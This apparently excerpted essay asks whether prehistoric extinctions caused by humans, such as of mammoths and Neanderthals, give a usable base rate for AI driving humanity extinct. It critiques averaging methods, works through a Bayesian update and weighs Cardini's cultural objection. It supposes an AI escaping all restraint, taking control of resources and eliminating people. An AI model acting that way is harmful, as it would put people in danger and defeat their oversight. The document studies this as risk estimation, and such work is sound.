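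The study's summary gives a weighted average of 6.69% for the 50-year risk, or 0.524% if the average is geometric. The geometric average is lower because it multiplies the estimates instead of adding them, so one tiny estimate can pull it far down. For estimates of 50% and 0.05%, the ordinary, or arithmetic, average is about 25%, almost all of it from the larger estimate. Freitas-Groff took the geometric average of the odds, which for this pair gives a probability of about 2.2%. He replaced zeros with the smallest estimate above zero, because a single zero would make a geometric average zero.

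The arithmetic average therefore depends mostly on what people did. Before weighting or adjusting for time, the three undivided figures for past losses make up about three-quarters of the sum of the 17 estimates. The geometric average depends much more on the many small estimates, most of which Freitas-Groff got by dividing the human figures by the number of apes or primates. The detailed part of the study also gives different averages for the same 50 years, 8.24% and 0.907%. Freitas-Groff describes the work as rough and invites readers to change the weights.

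Averaging also hides a disagreement about what AI would be like. Someone who expects an AI to exceed people in intelligence by as much as people exceeded mammoths should use the undivided figures, while someone who thinks of it as one more clever species has reason to use the divided ones. An estimate of 6.69% fits neither view. Freitas-Groff leans toward thinking the figures are too low for AI, since the absolute level of intelligence may matter as well as the gap, but adds that they could be too high because people get to design the AI.

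Treating the share of species lost as humanity's chance of extinction also assumes that humanity is like a species drawn at random from the list. But the animals that died out were not a random sample, since slow breeders and species confined to one region were more likely to disappear. People breed slowly but live almost everywhere. The figures for past losses also count every loss in the period as caused by people, although specialists disagree about the cause.

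Projections of future extinctions have a similar weakness. The University of Arizona's *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* describes a study of the last 500 years by Kristen Saban and John Wiens, who found that extinctions of plants, arthropods and land vertebrates peaked about a century ago and have declined since. Most past losses came from invasive species on islands, whereas the main threat now is habitat destruction. If past extinctions are an unreliable guide to future ones, they are even less reliable as a guide to what a machine would do.

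Other reference classes give very different numbers. Using arithmetic averages over 50 years, Freitas-Groff got about 0.005% from known threats such as asteroids and biological weapons, 2.3% from serious defects in consumer products, and 3.9% from earlier inventions that might have seemed threatening. No invention has ended humanity, so the last figure comes largely from the formula's starting assumption. He combined all the classes in different ways and estimated the chance of human extinction by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. He observes that the estimate rises with the weight given to what people did to other animals.

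Critics of this method call it "reference-class tennis", because each side can answer one set of cases with another. Extinctions can even support opposite expectations about how quickly catastrophes happen. The Effective Altruism Forum post *things usually end slowly* uses past extinctions and collapses of civilisations to argue for assuming at the outset that catastrophes are slow. The post includes the caveat that these may be the wrong cases for judging risks to humanity. Freitas-Groff replies to the tennis objection that some classes are more plausible than others, and that it helps to see which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. This is a good reason to compare classes, but it gives only weak support to any single estimate that results.

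The study may be more useful as evidence about control. Freitas-Groff also estimated the share of humanity's resources that AGI might come to control, and got averages of about 16–26%, far above those for extinction. People use about half of the world's land, and many animal populations have shrunk without dying out. A base rate of extinctions doesn't count those losses, and the gorillas' survival doesn't show how much they depend on people.

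### A worked update

Someone who distrusts these averages can still ask how far the extinctions should change a prior opinion. Suppose that, before considering the continental extinctions, a reader gives a 30% chance (odds of 3 to 7) to the hypothesis that capable newcomers usually eliminate vulnerable species when nothing restrains them. The 30% should already account for the moa, so that they aren't counted twice.

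A *likelihood ratio* is the probability of a piece of evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. As an invented example, suppose the ratio is 5 if people caused the losses and 0.5 if they did not. Both ratios would be correct if people had a 5 in 9 chance of causing such losses when the hypothesis is true and a 1 in 9 chance when it is false.

If people caused the losses, the reader multiplies the odds by 5 and gets 15 to 7, or about 68%. If they did not, the odds halve to 1.5 to 7, or about 18%. A reader who is unsure of the cause should weight these two results by the probability of each cause. If human cause is 50% probable, this gives half of 68% plus half of 18%, or about 43%. If it is 90% probable, this gives about 63%. The last column shows the results if the first ratio is 2 instead of 5.

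| Probability that people caused the losses | Hypothesis, if the ratio for human cause is 5 | Hypothesis, if it is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 18% |
| 25% | 30% | 25% |
| 50% | 43% | 32% |
| 90% | 63% | 43% |
| 100% | 68% | 46% |

A climatic cause would count against the hypothesis. The animals of Australia and the Americas had never faced a human hunter, and nothing effectively restrained the people who arrived. If the animals would have survived had the climate not changed, then a capable newcomer lived beside vulnerable species without eliminating them, which should be unusual if the hypothesis is true. The extinctions can therefore weaken the argument about AI as well as support it. In this example, they support it only if the probability of a human cause is above about 24%.

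The choice of ratio matters as much as the history. A reader who is 90% sure that people caused the extinctions but uses a ratio of 2 ends up at 43%, the same as an undecided reader who uses a ratio of 5. Further excavation could change the probability that people were responsible, but it would do little to settle the ratio, which depends on how well the reader thinks people represent capable newcomers in general.

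The result is also weaker evidence about AI than it may seem. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI escapes all restraint, and that people would then be as vulnerable as the animals were. Suppose also that an unrestrained newcomer eliminates a vulnerable species 80% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 20% of the time if it is false. The chance that AI eliminates people would then be 3.1% for someone certain that climate caused the extinctions, and 6.1% for someone certain that people caused them. Settling the dispute over the mammoths would therefore at most double the estimate. Raising the chance that AI escapes restraint from 10% to 20% would also double it.

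### Many extinctions, one newcomer

The extinctions in Australia, North America and South America are not independent evidence, so we can't simply multiply their likelihood ratios. The same species arrived on all three continents with much the same abilities and needs, and if people are unusually destructive newcomers, they will be unusually destructive everywhere. Multiplying a ratio of 5 for each continent would raise the reader's 30% to 98%, which would overstate the evidence.

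The damage from people's separate arrivals varied with the place, the prey and the way people lived, and early settlers on many islands seem to have caused little. This variation can't show how much another capable agent would differ from people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Nancy Cartwright's view that a single careful experiment can sometimes support a general conclusion, if researchers control the materials and understand the background well. A chemist can learn how a pure compound behaves from one sample because every other sample is the same. Nobody has comparable grounds for thinking that all capable agents behave alike.

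Other newcomers are plentiful, but they resemble AI much less, so researchers have only one good comparison. Introduced mammals, for example, provide many independent cases, and most of them eliminated few species or none.

Writers on AI also tend to pick species that died out, and Steinhardt's choice of period has a similar effect. He concentrated on the last 50,000 years because the evidence is better, but the extinctions of that period are also the ones researchers most often blame on people. He acknowledges that climate or natural disasters drove most earlier mass extinctions. A fair sample would choose arrivals without regard to the outcome, then record what happened to the species already there.

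### Whether Neanderthals are a closer comparison

Neanderthals made tools, used fire and hunted many of the same animals as modern humans. They died out about 40,000 years ago, several thousand years after modern humans began spreading through Europe. In some ways they are a closer parallel than mammoths to humans living alongside AI. They could learn from modern humans and perhaps bargain with them. Modern humans also had little reason to hunt Neanderthals for food, so any harm would have come mainly through competition for game and land, or through fighting.

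The cause of the Neanderthals' disappearance is even less certain than that of the mammoths'. Neanderthals lived in small, scattered groups in an unstable climate, and a run of bad winters or a shortage of mates could have ended such groups. They also had children with modern humans, and most people whose ancestors lived outside Africa still carry some Neanderthal DNA, typically around 2%. A population that partly merges with the newcomers does not suffer quite the same fate as one that starves or is killed.

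A base rate is also hard to get from our relatives. By one rough count, the genus *Homo* has had about 18 species. If modern humans eliminated only the Neanderthals, that is one in 18, or about 6%, close to the arithmetic average in Freitas-Groff. But many of the 18 vanished before modern humans existed. The Neanderthals, the Denisovans of Asia and the small people of Flores were among those still alive when modern humans spread beyond Africa. That whole group is now extinct, a loss rate of 100%, but nobody knows how many of them modern humans eliminated.

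Neanderthals can also be counted as evidence about a different risk, extinction from natural causes. Freitas-Groff's estimate of that risk includes a figure of about one in 200,000 a year, based on how long Neanderthals existed. The figure assumes that they died out naturally. If modern humans caused their extinction, Neanderthals should instead be counted among the species lost to a capable newcomer.

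The gap in ability between modern humans and Neanderthals was also much smaller than the one that worries writers on AI. If a slight advantage was enough to displace the Neanderthals, a large one looks more dangerous. But if the two were about equally capable, numbers, disease or luck may explain the outcome better than intelligence does. Neanderthals are thus a closer match for people as the weaker party, but the gap they faced is less like the one between people and a far more capable machine.

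### Cardini's objection

Cardini argues that even if people caused most of the extinctions, it would not follow that people are destructive by nature. He calls such an extinction a "contingent accident", because the hunters almost certainly did not intend it. He argues that there are no genes for environmental destruction. Evolution gave people language, cooperation and skill with tools, and what they do with these depends largely on their culture.

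Cardini supports this with figures on energy use. Counting everything their society uses, an average hunter-gatherer needs about 6,000 kilocalories a day, a preindustrial European farmer used about 42,000, and an American today uses almost 250,000. Human biology has barely changed over that time, so it can't explain a fortyfold difference. He concludes that the richest industrial countries bear most of the blame for the present crisis, whatever caused the mammoths to die out.

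Cardini also worries about how people have used the idea that the weak must give way to the strong. He quotes James Carleton, a US general who campaigned against the Apache and Navajo, as saying that Native Americans were passing away as the mammoths and great sloths had before them. Carleton was describing as a law of nature something his own government was doing and could have stopped. The Apache and Navajo did not disappear. Anyone who uses the extinctions to predict what AI will do should avoid the same mistake, since people are still deciding how to build and use AI.

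The objection is strong against the claim that capable agents are bound to destroy weaker ones. It also weakens any base rate that treats destructiveness as a fixed property of a species, because the rate would change with the culture. It is weaker against the hypothesis in the worked update, which covers only unrestrained newcomers. A culture that protects wildlife is a form of restraint, so the hypothesis would not cover an AI with similar values.

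Cardini gives little reason to think that such restraint comes easily. Hunter-gatherers may not have known that they were driving other species extinct, but people today do know, and he writes that we still "seem unable to stop".
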